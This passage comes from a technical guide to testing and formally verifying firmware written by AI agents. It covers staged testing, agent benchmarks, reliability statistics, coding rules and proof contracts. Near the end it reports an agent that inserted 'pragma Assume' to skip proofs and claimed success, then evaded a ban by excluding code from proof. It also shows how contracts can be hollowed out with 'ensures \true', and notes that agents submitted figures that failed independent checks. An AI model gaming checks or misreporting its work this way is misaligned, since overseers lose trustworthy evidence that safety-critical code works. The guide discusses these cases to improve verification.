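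The "recalibrate after" line matters for hardware too. FlightGlobal reported that after the Seville crash, Airbus told operators to check every engine's control unit before the next flight, and again whenever they replaced an engine or a unit. A similar rule for the Lion Air sensor would have required a test after installation. Investigators could not establish whether anyone had properly tested that sensor.

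Range limits catch gross errors, such as an *a* of 1.0 that turns the filter off. But a limit of 20 metres per second would have allowed the inlet speed of 14.6, and the filter edit left *a* inside its allowed range. Limits are more useful when they come from the safety analysis. If a build had rejected any MCAS movement above the 0.6 degrees in the original assessment, Boeing's engineers would have had to revisit that limit before they could raise the value. An agent that can edit both the value and its limit can bypass this check, so the limit needs the same owner as the parameter.

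Data files also need protection after they leave the repository. At start-up, the device can recalculate a file's checksum, a number computed from all its bytes, and a mismatch reveals missing or damaged data. The file should also carry a version number, so the program can reject data meant for another release, and the serial number of its hardware, so one engine cannot run on another's values. On the A400M, such a check would have helped only if its result had reached the crew before take-off. A valid checksum proves only that the data have not changed since someone stored them. A file full of starting guesses would pass, so someone still has to test the stored file, rather than the agent's working copy, against the measurements.

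## Testing on simulated and real hardware

A test can show that code violates a constraint only if the test setup includes whatever imposes that constraint. A laptop running unit tests has no motor that could overheat and no other tasks competing for the processor. Engineers therefore test firmware in stages, each replacing a stand-in with something closer to the real device.

### The sequence of tests

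The usual sequence has six stages. Later stages cost more and find faults that earlier ones cannot.

| Stage | What runs | Timing faults | Interface faults | Calibration faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | Nothing yet | None | Mismatched types, and units if the types carry them | None |
| Unit test | Single functions, usually on a developer's computer | Almost none | Wrong conversions, if the test uses the real driver | Wrong formulas |
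| Emulated processor | The compiled firmware, with simulated sensors | Frozen tasks, missing timeouts | Wrong register bits, byte order or pin polarity | Factors that disagree with the datasheet |
| Closed-loop simulation | The firmware and a simulated process that responds to it | Reactions too slow for the process | Reversed signs, old data still in use | Limits and filters that do not suit the simulated process |
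| Hardware in the loop | The real controller and a process simulated in real time | Missed deadlines, jitter | Electrical and network faults | Values wrong for the real controller |
| Field trial | The whole product | Faults that need long running or rare coincidences | Mismatches between real parts | Values wrong for the real sensor, motor or load |

The doubled temperature offset in the motor controller would show up in a test on an emulated processor, because the simulated sensor's byte passes through the real driver.

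The motor-current filter whose task period changed needs a closed-loop test, in which the software controls a process and receives its responses. This test shows that the shutoff comes too late when the simulated motor jams.

The late monitor in the brake controller is harder to catch. An emulator that runs faster than the real chip may show every task finishing on time. Even a test on the real chip may not trigger the rare combination of events that causes the longest delay.

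A field trial includes all the real parts, but discovering a fault during one is dangerous. For example, an A400M crashed on a test flight.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, automated the early stages of testing for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A language model's code had to compile and pass static checks and unit tests before it could run in a driving simulator. When a unit test failed, the system withheld the details so that the model would not fit its code to that test. The language models are long outdated, but withholding test details still suits any agent that edits code until the tests pass.

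### Firmware on an emulated processor

*EmbedGym* (November 2026) measures how much it helps agents to run their firmware and change what its sensors detect. Its emulators run the same compiled file that an engineer would load onto the chip. The researchers connected the emulators to models of 41 components, such as sensors and displays, and to a circuit simulator and imitation Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. An agent can set physical quantities such as temperature, trigger actions such as button presses, and read pin states, displays and messages.

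The benchmark has 598 tasks on six combinations of processor and programming framework. A hidden test for each task changes the inputs at fixed times and checks how the hardware responds. For example, it might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and then check that the display shows 31 and the alarm light is on. The firmware passes only if it satisfies every check.

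Eight AI models attempted every task at three levels of feedback, which makes 8 × 598 × 3 = 14,352 runs.

| Feedback | What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compile only | Build the firmware and read compiler errors | 79.9% |
| Logs | Also run the firmware and read what it printed | 80.8% |
| Control of inputs | Also change inputs and inspect components | 89.1% |

In the compile-only runs, the code compiled 99.7% of the time, but 19.9% of the compiled firmware failed the hidden test. This failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% across models and reached 73% in the worst combination of model and platform.

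One task shows why logs added only 0.9 percentage points. The firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient light every second and report both readings. The agent wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero.

- With the compiler alone, the agent saw no errors and submitted the firmware.
- With logs, it saw an ultraviolet reading of 0 and an ambient reading of 45,000. This looked right, because a sensor indoors normally detects no ultraviolet light.
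- With control of the inputs, it set the ultraviolet level to 1,500 and still read zero two seconds later. It found the wrong bit, corrected it and confirmed a reading of 1,500.

With logs, 7.1% of all runs went from failing to passing compared with the compile-only runs, and 6.1% went from passing to failing. *EmbedGym* attributes the new failures to idle readings that misled the agents. But the agents started afresh at each level, so some results probably changed by chance.

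Control of the inputs helped most with analogue sensors, whose output is a varying voltage. Of the runs on such sensors that had failed with the compiler alone, 29% succeeded with logs and 83% with control of the inputs. For tasks that communicated over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, 21% succeeded with logs and 27% with control of the inputs. The logs for those tasks already showed many of the faults through the other device's replies.

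Extra steps did not make up for missing feedback. Over the 30 steps after the first successful build, the pass rate rose by 4.5 percentage points with the compiler alone, 9.5 with logs and 18.2 with control of the inputs.

The researchers examined 309 runs that failed with the compiler alone and passed with full control. In 33.0% of them, a reversed threshold or pin polarity showed up only when an input changed. In another 27.2%, varying the inputs revealed driver errors such as a wrong register address or scaling formula. A reviewer can easily miss these interface faults because they are not apparent from the code.

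They also examined 501 runs that still failed with full control, leaving out failures caused by the test set-up:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked a bug visible in its own simulator output | 43.1% |
| The agent tried only normal inputs and missed the failing case | 34.9% |
| The agent ran out of steps or budget | 18.8% |

In the largest group of faults, the test had worked but the agent had misread the result. Automatically comparing results with the required values could catch many of these faults, as long as someone other than the agent sets those values. For the second group, someone who knows how the device can fail needs to supply test cases, such as a list of the readings that a broken sensor produces.

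### How often weak checks accept bad firmware

*EmbedGym* also tested two weaker checks from earlier benchmarks. One accepts any firmware that compiles, and 29.0% to 38.7% of the firmware it accepted failed the hardware tests, depending on the processor. The other relies on messages that a language model added to the firmware to report whether it works, and 24.9% to 37.6% of the firmware it accepted failed.

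Of every 100 programs that passed one of these checks, about 25 to 39 were wrong. This differs from the share of wrong programs that each check lets through, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. A compile-only check lets through every wrong program that compiles.

The hardware tests ran in simulation, so the researchers compared them with real boards. For each of 30 tasks, they chose one program that had passed in simulation and one that had failed. The boards gave the same result for 59 of the 60 programs, including all 30 that had passed. This is good agreement, but with only 30 passing programs, the true rate at which such programs fail on real boards could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

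The one mismatch between simulation and hardware came from a compass task. According to its datasheet, the magnetic sensor keeps its old readings until the program has read all three axes. The agent's program read only two, so in simulation the compass heading froze at its first value. The real board had a compatible copy of the sensor that didn't hold old readings this way, so the faulty program appeared to work. A manufacturer that tested with the copy and later switched to the original sensor would have shipped the fault.

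The strongest of the eight models, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks when it controlled the inputs. Two others, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, have successors in the same test.

### A simulated process that responds

*EmbedGym*'s hidden tests follow a fixed schedule of inputs, but in a real control loop, the firmware's output also changes what its sensors read next. García-Carrasco and colleagues (October 2026) tested this feedback with five control tasks, including the tank pump described earlier.

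In their heating task, the firmware controls a chamber's heater. It must switch the heater on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C, and normally leave it unchanged in between. The temperature must never exceed 56 °C. The simulated chamber responds with a lag, so it keeps warming for a while after the heater goes off.

Suppose the chamber warms by 1 °C per second and continues at that rate for five seconds after the heater switches off. If the controller waits until 52 °C to switch the heater off, the temperature reaches 57 °C and exceeds the limit. This controller would still pass a unit test that supplies a reading of 53 °C, because it switches the heater off at that reading. The written brief therefore also requires the firmware to switch the heater off early if the temperature is rising between 50 and 52 °C. Switching off at 50 °C would give a peak of 55 °C.

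The simulation must have the right lag to expose the error. With a lag of three seconds, the temperature under the simple controller would peak at 55 °C, and the controller would pass. A closed-loop test therefore depends on measurements of the real process, as a calibration parameter does.

When they had to rely on their own checks, gpt-5.4 and qwen3.5-27B solved the heating task every time. Three weaker Qwen models mostly failed the hidden unit tests, before their firmware reached the simulated chamber.

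In the benchmark, seven models attempted five tasks under four feedback conditions, three times each, for 420 runs in total. The table gives the number of successes out of 15.

| Model | One attempt, no testing tools | Own checks only | Told pass or fail | Told failure details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
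| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fifteen runs leave a lot of uncertainty. With its own checks, gpt-5.4 passed 93% of them, but the 95% confidence interval is 70% to 99%. The intervals for qwen3.5-27B (36% to 80%) and gpt-5.4-mini (30% to 75%) overlap so much that the difference between those two is weak evidence that either is better. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 44 to 49 percentage points.

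Even these intervals may be too narrow for predicting results on new tasks. Three attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so 15 runs on five tasks give less information than 15 different tasks would.

The number of tests an agent ran was a poor predictor of its success. With only its own checks, qwen3.5-9B tested its code an average of 38.5 times per run and solved two of 15 tasks. The strongest model, gpt-5.4, ran 2.6 tests on average and solved 14. A code change with a long record of test runs may come from an agent that was struggling.

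All seven models in this benchmark are now outdated. *EmbedGym*, published a month later, already used the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations. The Qwen models also ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

Neither benchmark uses safety-certified software. *EmbedGym*'s tasks include a keypad lock and a water-level display. García-Carrasco and colleagues' firmware receives its readings as lines of text, such as a temperature of 47, so it never has to configure a sensor's registers. Both benchmarks run some firmware on QEMU, whose timing differs from a real chip's, so an agent's code could pass either one even if its worst-case execution time is too long for the product.

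### Real controllers and real radios

A hardware-in-the-loop rig can measure that time because the firmware runs on the real controller. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) describes such a rig for a petrol engine. One computer simulates the engine, vehicle, driver and surroundings in real time, and exchanges sensor readings and commands with the engine controller. Engineers can inject faults such as a false pedal signal. This rig uses a development computer in place of the production controller, so timing measured on it may still differ from the product's.

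One example requirement covers an implausible pedal or throttle signal. The controller must fall back on the last plausible pedal position, and the engine speed must not exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for longer than 500 ms. A test of this requirement checks the pedal interface, the reaction time and the engine calibration together.

The recordings stored for the study contain one sample every half second. That is too coarse to tell whether an excess lasted 450 or 550 ms, so checking this requirement would need more frequent samples.

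Rigs can produce more data than people can read. According to Abboush and colleagues, one test run may record hundreds of signals, 1,000 to 10,000 times a second, for several hours, and a full campaign can include thousands of runs. Their system automatically checks each recording against the safety requirements, then passes only the violations to a small language model, which identified the fault correctly in 81.6% of cases. Because the violation is recorded before the model diagnoses it, a wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time but doesn't hide the violation.

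*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a bench of real radio equipment. In the hardest task, the agent had to program a small tag that sends data by switching its antenna to reflect another transmitter's signal, and a commercial receiver had to accept the data. If the tag's timer is wrong by half a percent, the firmware compiles and runs without error, but the receiver rejects every packet. Neither device reports a fault that would lead an engineer to the timer.

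Six models attempted four tasks, once with ordinary programming tools and once with LoopHIL. LoopHIL turned the instruments' raw signals into measurements such as frequency and bit rate. It checked the equipment in order and reported the first device that failed. It also provided expert notes and blocked any command that would exceed legal limits on radio transmissions.

The agents completed 13 of 24 runs (54%) with ordinary tools and 79% with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, the share rose from one run in six to five in six. The agents had access to the radio equipment in both conditions, so the gain came from the combined measurements, checks and notes. Shah and colleagues did not test these parts separately, and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

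With ordinary tools, the agents also submitted seven results that appeared to meet the targets but failed an independent check against the hardware. All seven came from the two smallest models. This is a good reason to have the rig record the measurements rather than rely on the agent's reported figures.

LoopHIL's own checks also had a weakness. Its laboratory receiver tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver, so a tag could pass the checks and still fail with the commercial one. Shah and colleagues therefore graded success with the commercial receiver separately. As with the copied compass sensor, the test is convincing only if it uses the part that will be in the product.

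### Checking commands for a Mars rover

Engineers can also test an AI's output in a detailed simulation before first using it. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two AI-planned drives in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude models used orbital images and terrain slope data to choose the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose these waypoints.

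Mars is too far away for anyone to steer the Perseverance rover in real time, so engineers had to check its drive commands beforehand. They ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values that the rover reports about itself. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

This check was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. NASA JPL does not report whether the replica exposed any errors, so the case shows that such a check is practical but not how many faults it catches.

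The task was also easier to check than a change to firmware. Each test covered a single known route and rover, while a new version of a brake controller has to work for years on every road and in every car that receives it.

### How much a failure-free test can prove

Even a perfect rig cannot test all those situations, so engineers may ask how long a system must run without failure before they can trust it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), answer this with a simple model. Suppose a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with a small probability *p*. The probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

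P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The failure rate per hour is r = Kp, so the probability of no failure in *t* hours is about e^(−rt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the test must last so long that a system with rate *r* would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one device |
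|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The same arithmetic applies to separate trials, which is why 30 successful boards rule out only an error rate above about 3/30, or 10%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites one failure in a billion hours as the limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, although the official figure excluded software faults. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

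Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make the test practical. Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails on average once in ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

A failure-free test of realistic length therefore supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini show this in another way, with Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without failure is

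R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another ten hours is 1,000/1,010, or 99%, but the probability that it will survive another 1,000 hours is only 50%. Greater confidence requires strong evidence from other sources. An observer who gives the system even odds of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test would have needed essentially the same belief before the test began.

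Finding and fixing bugs during the test does not remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

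### Faster tests and lower targets

Simulation can reduce the calendar time needed for testing. If 100,000 emulators each ran ten times faster than the real device, they would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) also says that cheap computers have made very long tests feasible on emulators. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is correct and detects every failure.

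*EmbedGym* compared simulation with real boards, but its 30 successful programs are too few to rule out that the simulator wrongly passes one program in 15. If it does, billions of simulated hours could repeat the same mistake. The inputs must also resemble real use. The Patriot's clock error grew with running time, so short tests would have missed it no matter how many were run.

Systems that act rarely are easier to test. An emergency shutdown system may receive a real demand once a year, and a rig can simulate thousands of demands in a day. To show that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, testers need it to handle about 30,000 demands without failing. Guidance for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow designers to assume a lower failure rate than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. If the plant needed greater reliability,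 they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

This approach also suits a product in which agents often change the main software. A simple, independent cutoff that the agents are not allowed to edit can prevent some accidents even if the main software fails, and engineers can test the cutoff far more thoroughly than that software.

Researchers disagree about what else follows from these limits. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for software such as avionics. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that some respected engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether. The two still consider probability the natural way to express doubt. They also argue that testing has no single fixed limit, because the reliability that can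 be claimed depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### What to test again after a change

Every change weakens the evidence from testing, because the failure-free hours were recorded on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce a system's reliability by any amount. To regain the earlier confidence through testing alone, engineers would have to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. If an agent changes the software every day, no version accumulates much of this evidence.

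Regression tests address part of the verification problem, and agents badly need them. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with chains of requests, regressions were the most common type of first failure for every agent, at 37% to 55%. In these cases, the agent implemented the new request but broke something it had not been asked to change.

Of the 1,251 regressions that made an existing hidden test fail, 1,111 broke a test for an earlier request in the same chain, which means the agent had broken its own earlier work. A project that saves the tests from every change and reruns them all after each new change should catch many such errors. These were Python projects, where running every test usually takes little time and computation.

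When running every test takes too long, a tool can help select which ones to run. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gives the agent a map that links each part of the code to the tests that depend on it. Before submitting a change, the agent uses the map to find the relevant tests, runs them and fixes what it has broken. In one experiment, the share of tasks solved rose from 24% to 32%.

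In firmware, a map of this kind leaves out important links. The brake controller's monitor may never call the wheel-speed code, but it misses its deadline when that code takes longer, because both share a processor. The choice of tests therefore has to follow the hardware and the physical process as well as the code:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A calculation | The function and everything that uses its result |
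| Execution time, period, priority or a lock | The response time of every task on that processor, and every filter or control constant that depends on the period |
| A signal format or driver | Every component that sends or receives the signal, with the real driver in place |
| A calibration parameter | Every safety function that uses it, in a closed loop and on the hardware it belongs to |
| The compiler, its settings or a shared library | The whole sequence, because the compiled code may differ anywhere |
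| A sensor, motor or processor | The driver, the calibration and the timing, with the exact part that will be in the product |

According to the table, the wheel-speed edit therefore needs a test of the monitor's response time. The test must make all three tasks ready at the same moment and use inputs that trigger the longest path through the new checks.

Another test runs the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs and compares their outputs and finishing times. Any difference the task did not require needs an explanation. In the motor controller, the changed filter period would show up as a later shutoff, even if nobody had written a test for it, but only if the recording included a jammed motor. The test is also limited for closed-loop systems, where the two versions would soon receive different inputs because they affect the process differently.

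The final tests should use the exact compiled file that will go into the product. Extra logging added for a test can slow the firmware, and removing it afterwards changes the timing again.

Most teams cannot repeat thousands of rig runs after every edit. They can run the compiler, unit tests and emulator after each edit, a closed-loop simulation overnight, and the full rig tests before a release. By then an agent may have made dozens of changes, and a missed timing deadline on the rig could come from any one of them, or from several that each added a fraction of a millisecond. To find the cause, engineers need the changes stored separately so they can remove one at a time and repeat the test.

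## Static analysis and formal proof

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. Static analysis tools check code without running it, and formal proof can cover every input. In both cases, the result applies only to the properties checked.

### What each method establishes

| Method | What it takes in | What a clean result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | Source code | The code avoids listed error-prone constructs | Whether the code does its job |
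| Data-flow analysis | Source code, sometimes with input ranges | For example, no path reads a variable before setting it | Wrong formulas that produce valid values |
| Model checking | A model of the system and a property | No reachable state of the model breaks the property | Differences between the model and the device |
| Deductive proof | Source code and a contract for each function | The code meets its contract for every permitted input | Anything the contract leaves out |

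MISRA C, from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, is the best-known set of coding rules for C in vehicles. Developers must always follow its mandatory rules, may break a required rule only with a written justification, and should normally follow the advisory ones.

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach. Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. Engineers therefore have to leave detail out of the model. Deductive proof avoids listing states by reasoning about formulas, usually with an automatic solver. Solvers can be fragile, and Donaldson notes that merely renaming a variable can make a successful proof fail.

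### One function and its contract

Scania trucks warn the driver when the steering fluid is low. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen et al., 2026) describes how the software waits for several consistent readings to prevent false alarms. The simplified function below runs every 10 ms, raising a counter while the fluid is low and lowering it otherwise. The warning comes on when the counter reaches 500, after five seconds, and goes off when it returns to 0.

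```c
/*@ requires 0 <= timer <= 500;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  0 <= \result <= 500;
    ensures  low != 0 && timer < 500 ==> \result == timer + 1;
    ensures  low == 0 && timer > 0   ==> \result == timer - 1; */
int update(int low, int timer) {
    if (low != 0 && timer < 500) return timer + 1;
    if (low == 0 && timer > 0)   return timer - 1;
    return timer;
}
```

The comment is the function's contract. The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the function must guarantee in return, and `assigns \nothing` means the function changes no outside data.

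The prover turns the code and contract into proof obligations, statements that must all be true for the code to meet the contract. The first `return` produces this one, among others:

if 0 ≤ timer ≤ 500 and timer < 500, then 0 ≤ timer + 1 ≤ 500.

A solver can prove this for all values of `timer`. If an agent deleted the check `timer < 500`, the proof would fail, because a timer of 500 would become 501. The prover can also show that the addition never overflows and that every caller it analyses meets the precondition.

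But when the timer is at 500 and the fluid is still low, the contract requires only a result between 0 and 500. A version that returned 0 in that case would pass the proof and switch the warning off. An extra `ensures` line can fix this, and the contract needs another for a timer of 0.

Other faults lie outside the contract. If the sensor driver returns 1 for a full tank, the warning works backwards. If an agent changes the task period to 20 ms, the warning takes ten seconds instead of five. The proof succeeds in both cases. It also gives no limit on the function's running time.

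### Rule compliance and working code

The function above behaves correctly but breaks at least two MISRA C rules. It has several `return` statements, which violates an advisory rule, and its `if` branches lack braces, which violates a required rule.

Code can also satisfy most rules and still not work. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++, the related standard for C++. Each program had between 13 and 67 violations, and the one with the fewest, from DeepSeek, did not compile. The study used one prompt and models that are now old, and most of ChatGPT's violations were in its test code rather than the checksums.

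Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, gave six AI assistants two tasks in C, three times each, which produced 36 files. A simple checksum caused few problems, with averages of 0.3 to 2.3 violations per file. The harder task was an encoder that removes zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end:

| Assistant | Average violations per file | Working files out of 3 |
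|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 (one after a correction) |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 |

Öztop suggests that Claude may have prioritized following the rules over getting the algorithm right. Three files are too few to establish that, and the assistants with the most violations did not produce the most reliable code. But the results show that a report of almost no rule violations is poor evidence that code works.

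Violation counts also mix trivial and serious problems. Of the 132 violations in the encoder task, 68 were extra `return` statements, while three were pointer calculations that could lead to an invalid memory address. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, which added more code that could contain violations.

### Contracts for truck software

Amilon and colleagues combined coding rules, data-flow analysis and proof on two Scania modules. One controls the steering-fluid warning, and the other blocks a gearbox when using it could make the engine run too fast.

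The researchers wrote contracts for the functions and an interface contract for each module. The interface contract lists the functions that other modules may call, the outside functions that the module may call, and the required order of calls. Function contracts alone may allow a harmful extra call, because the call may affect something they don't cover. In one example, one wrong letter in a function name makes a module write to a different warning signal. The researchers' tool, VerNFR, detects such calls, as well as variables that the code reads before setting, but it cannot yet check the order of calls.

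The same checks then ran on Scania's own code and on modules written by two language models:

| Module | Author | Proof of function contracts | MISRA C check | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Scania engineers | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Scania engineers | Passed | Failed | Passed |
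| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

Two of the six generated modules passed every check, but neither of the human-written modules did. The prover proved all the obligations for the human-written modules, but their code violated MISRA C rules. Amilon and colleagues attribute these violations to Scania's own adaptations of the standard. In the steering-fluid module, all the violations were in shared header files.

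The three timeouts at the prover's ten-minute limit do not show whether the generated steering-fluid code is correct. Sonnet's versions were about twice as long as Scania's, and an agent that adds helper functions normally has to supply contracts for them too. These experiments were preliminary, and GPT-4o is long outdated.

Writing the contracts and checking Scania's code against them took about two weeks per module. The 88-line steering-fluid module needed 236 lines of function contracts and 35 lines of interface contract. The written requirements were so poor that the researchers consulted Scania's code to resolve ambiguities, which would not be possible for a new module.

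### Checking a model of time

The model checker UPPAAL shows how several components behave together over time, which function contracts like these do not. It uses timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. For instance, a transition might be possible only when a clock reads 75.

*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects UPPAAL to language models. The user describes a requirement in ordinary language, and the AI proposes a model and a formal query. UPPAAL checks the query and, if the query fails, can return a sequence of steps that breaks the requirement.

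In one case, a controller had to push black boxes off a conveyor belt and let red ones pass. Each black box started the same timer, and the controller pushed when it reached 75. But the next black box could arrive after only 10 time units and restart the timer, so the first box passed unsorted. Claude suspected the fault, UPPAAL confirmed it, and Claude gave each black box its own timer.

Claude then put the single timer back, and UPPAAL reported the fault again. The same AI writes both the model and the query, and it could write a query that passes no matter what the controller does. Dolog and colleagues therefore recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model.

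Checks with UPPAAL also showed that some of Claude's predictions were wrong. In a network with scheduled transmission times, Claude predicted that one of 64 combinations of clock errors would cause a missed deadline, but an exhaustive search found two. In another version of the network, a fault appeared in only three of 2,000 random simulations, while the exhaustive search found it in half a second.

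The result still depended on how the clocks were modeled. When all events on a device shared the same clock error, the schedule tolerated errors of up to two time units. When each event had its own independent error, UPPAAL reported missed deadlines even with perfect clocks. Only someone who knows the hardware can decide which model is right.

### From generated code to three provers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that extracts the formal model from the code. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in a restricted form of Java, and FORGE translates it into the notations of three verification tools:

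- Dafny proves that each transition between operating modes meets its contract.
- FDR4 explores the controller's behaviour and checks that it cannot get stuck or loop endlessly without responding to events.
- Isabelle proves that every mode has an available operation and that certain conditions always hold.

FORGE turns each failure into a correction request that points to the relevant Java code, and the agent tries again. On three robot controllers of 221 to 618 lines, all 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts did. Wei and colleagues also ran the agent 15 times with feedback from compiling and translating the code but without the verifiers' results. Every one of those runs ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

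Of the 30 failures, 11 were programs that did not compile and another 10 contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, so the total overstates the number of dangerous controllers. In a later run, Isabelle rejected a final state that had no operations, although the Java program behaved harmlessly in that state.

Early versions of FORGE sometimes generated obligations that were true of any program, so the verifiers passed code without proving anything useful. Wei and colleagues strengthened the obligations and added an audit for such cases. They have not yet shown that the extracted model always has the same meaning as the Java code, so a translation error could still invalidate the proof.

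### Defects that survived proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) tried proof on a much larger scale. Agents using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote encryption and secure communication software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. The prover, GNATprove, verified 49,280 proof obligations across 77,700 lines of code. A human had written one data structure, which accounted for 5,039 of them.

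This is security software that doesn't control motors or sensors. Philipp proved that the code for established algorithms such as AES encryption computes the right result. For the newer encryption schemes and the communication protocols, Philipp mostly proved only that run-time errors such as overflows cannot occur.

One defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Both ends derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

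required: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

written: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The symbol ‖ means joining values. No proof obligation covered the order of the joined values, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange between the two computers also worked, because it did not use the derived keys. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated successfully, because both would have contained the same error.

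Another defect was in an encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest parameter set. The code passed its proofs and the official test data for that set, and the error appeared only with the test data for larger sets. A driver that works with only one of the sensors it is meant to support could pass its checks in the same way.

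Proofs of correct output also don't cover timing. If encryption takes slightly longer with some keys than with others, an attacker may be able to infer the key from the delays. Philipp added automated tests for such differences and required the agent's code to pass them. Because these are tests rather than proofs, they could miss a leak. They also don't check whether a task meets its deadline, only whether its running time depends on secret data.

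Philipp estimates that supervising the agent takes 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. That is a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 when review and preparing the agent's instructions are included. The proofs for both versions show only that run-time errors cannot occur, so the estimate does not apply to proofs of full correctness.

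### Agents that weaken a check

In one of Philipp's early modules, the agent could not prove some obligations. It added `pragma Assume`, a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this use of the command, but the agent later used a different setting to exclude code from proof in many places. Blocking that setting automatically was not practical, because some code, such as network access, needs it.

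*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) distinguishes this kind of cheating, in which the model assumes what it should prove, from changing what has to be proved. In the steering-fluid contract, an agent could replace the postcondition with `ensures \true`, which is always satisfied, or the precondition with `requires \false`, which no input satisfies. Any code would then pass. The training method in *SpecRL* (2026) scores such contracts zero, because a model could otherwise learn to write them instead of useful contracts that are harder to prove.

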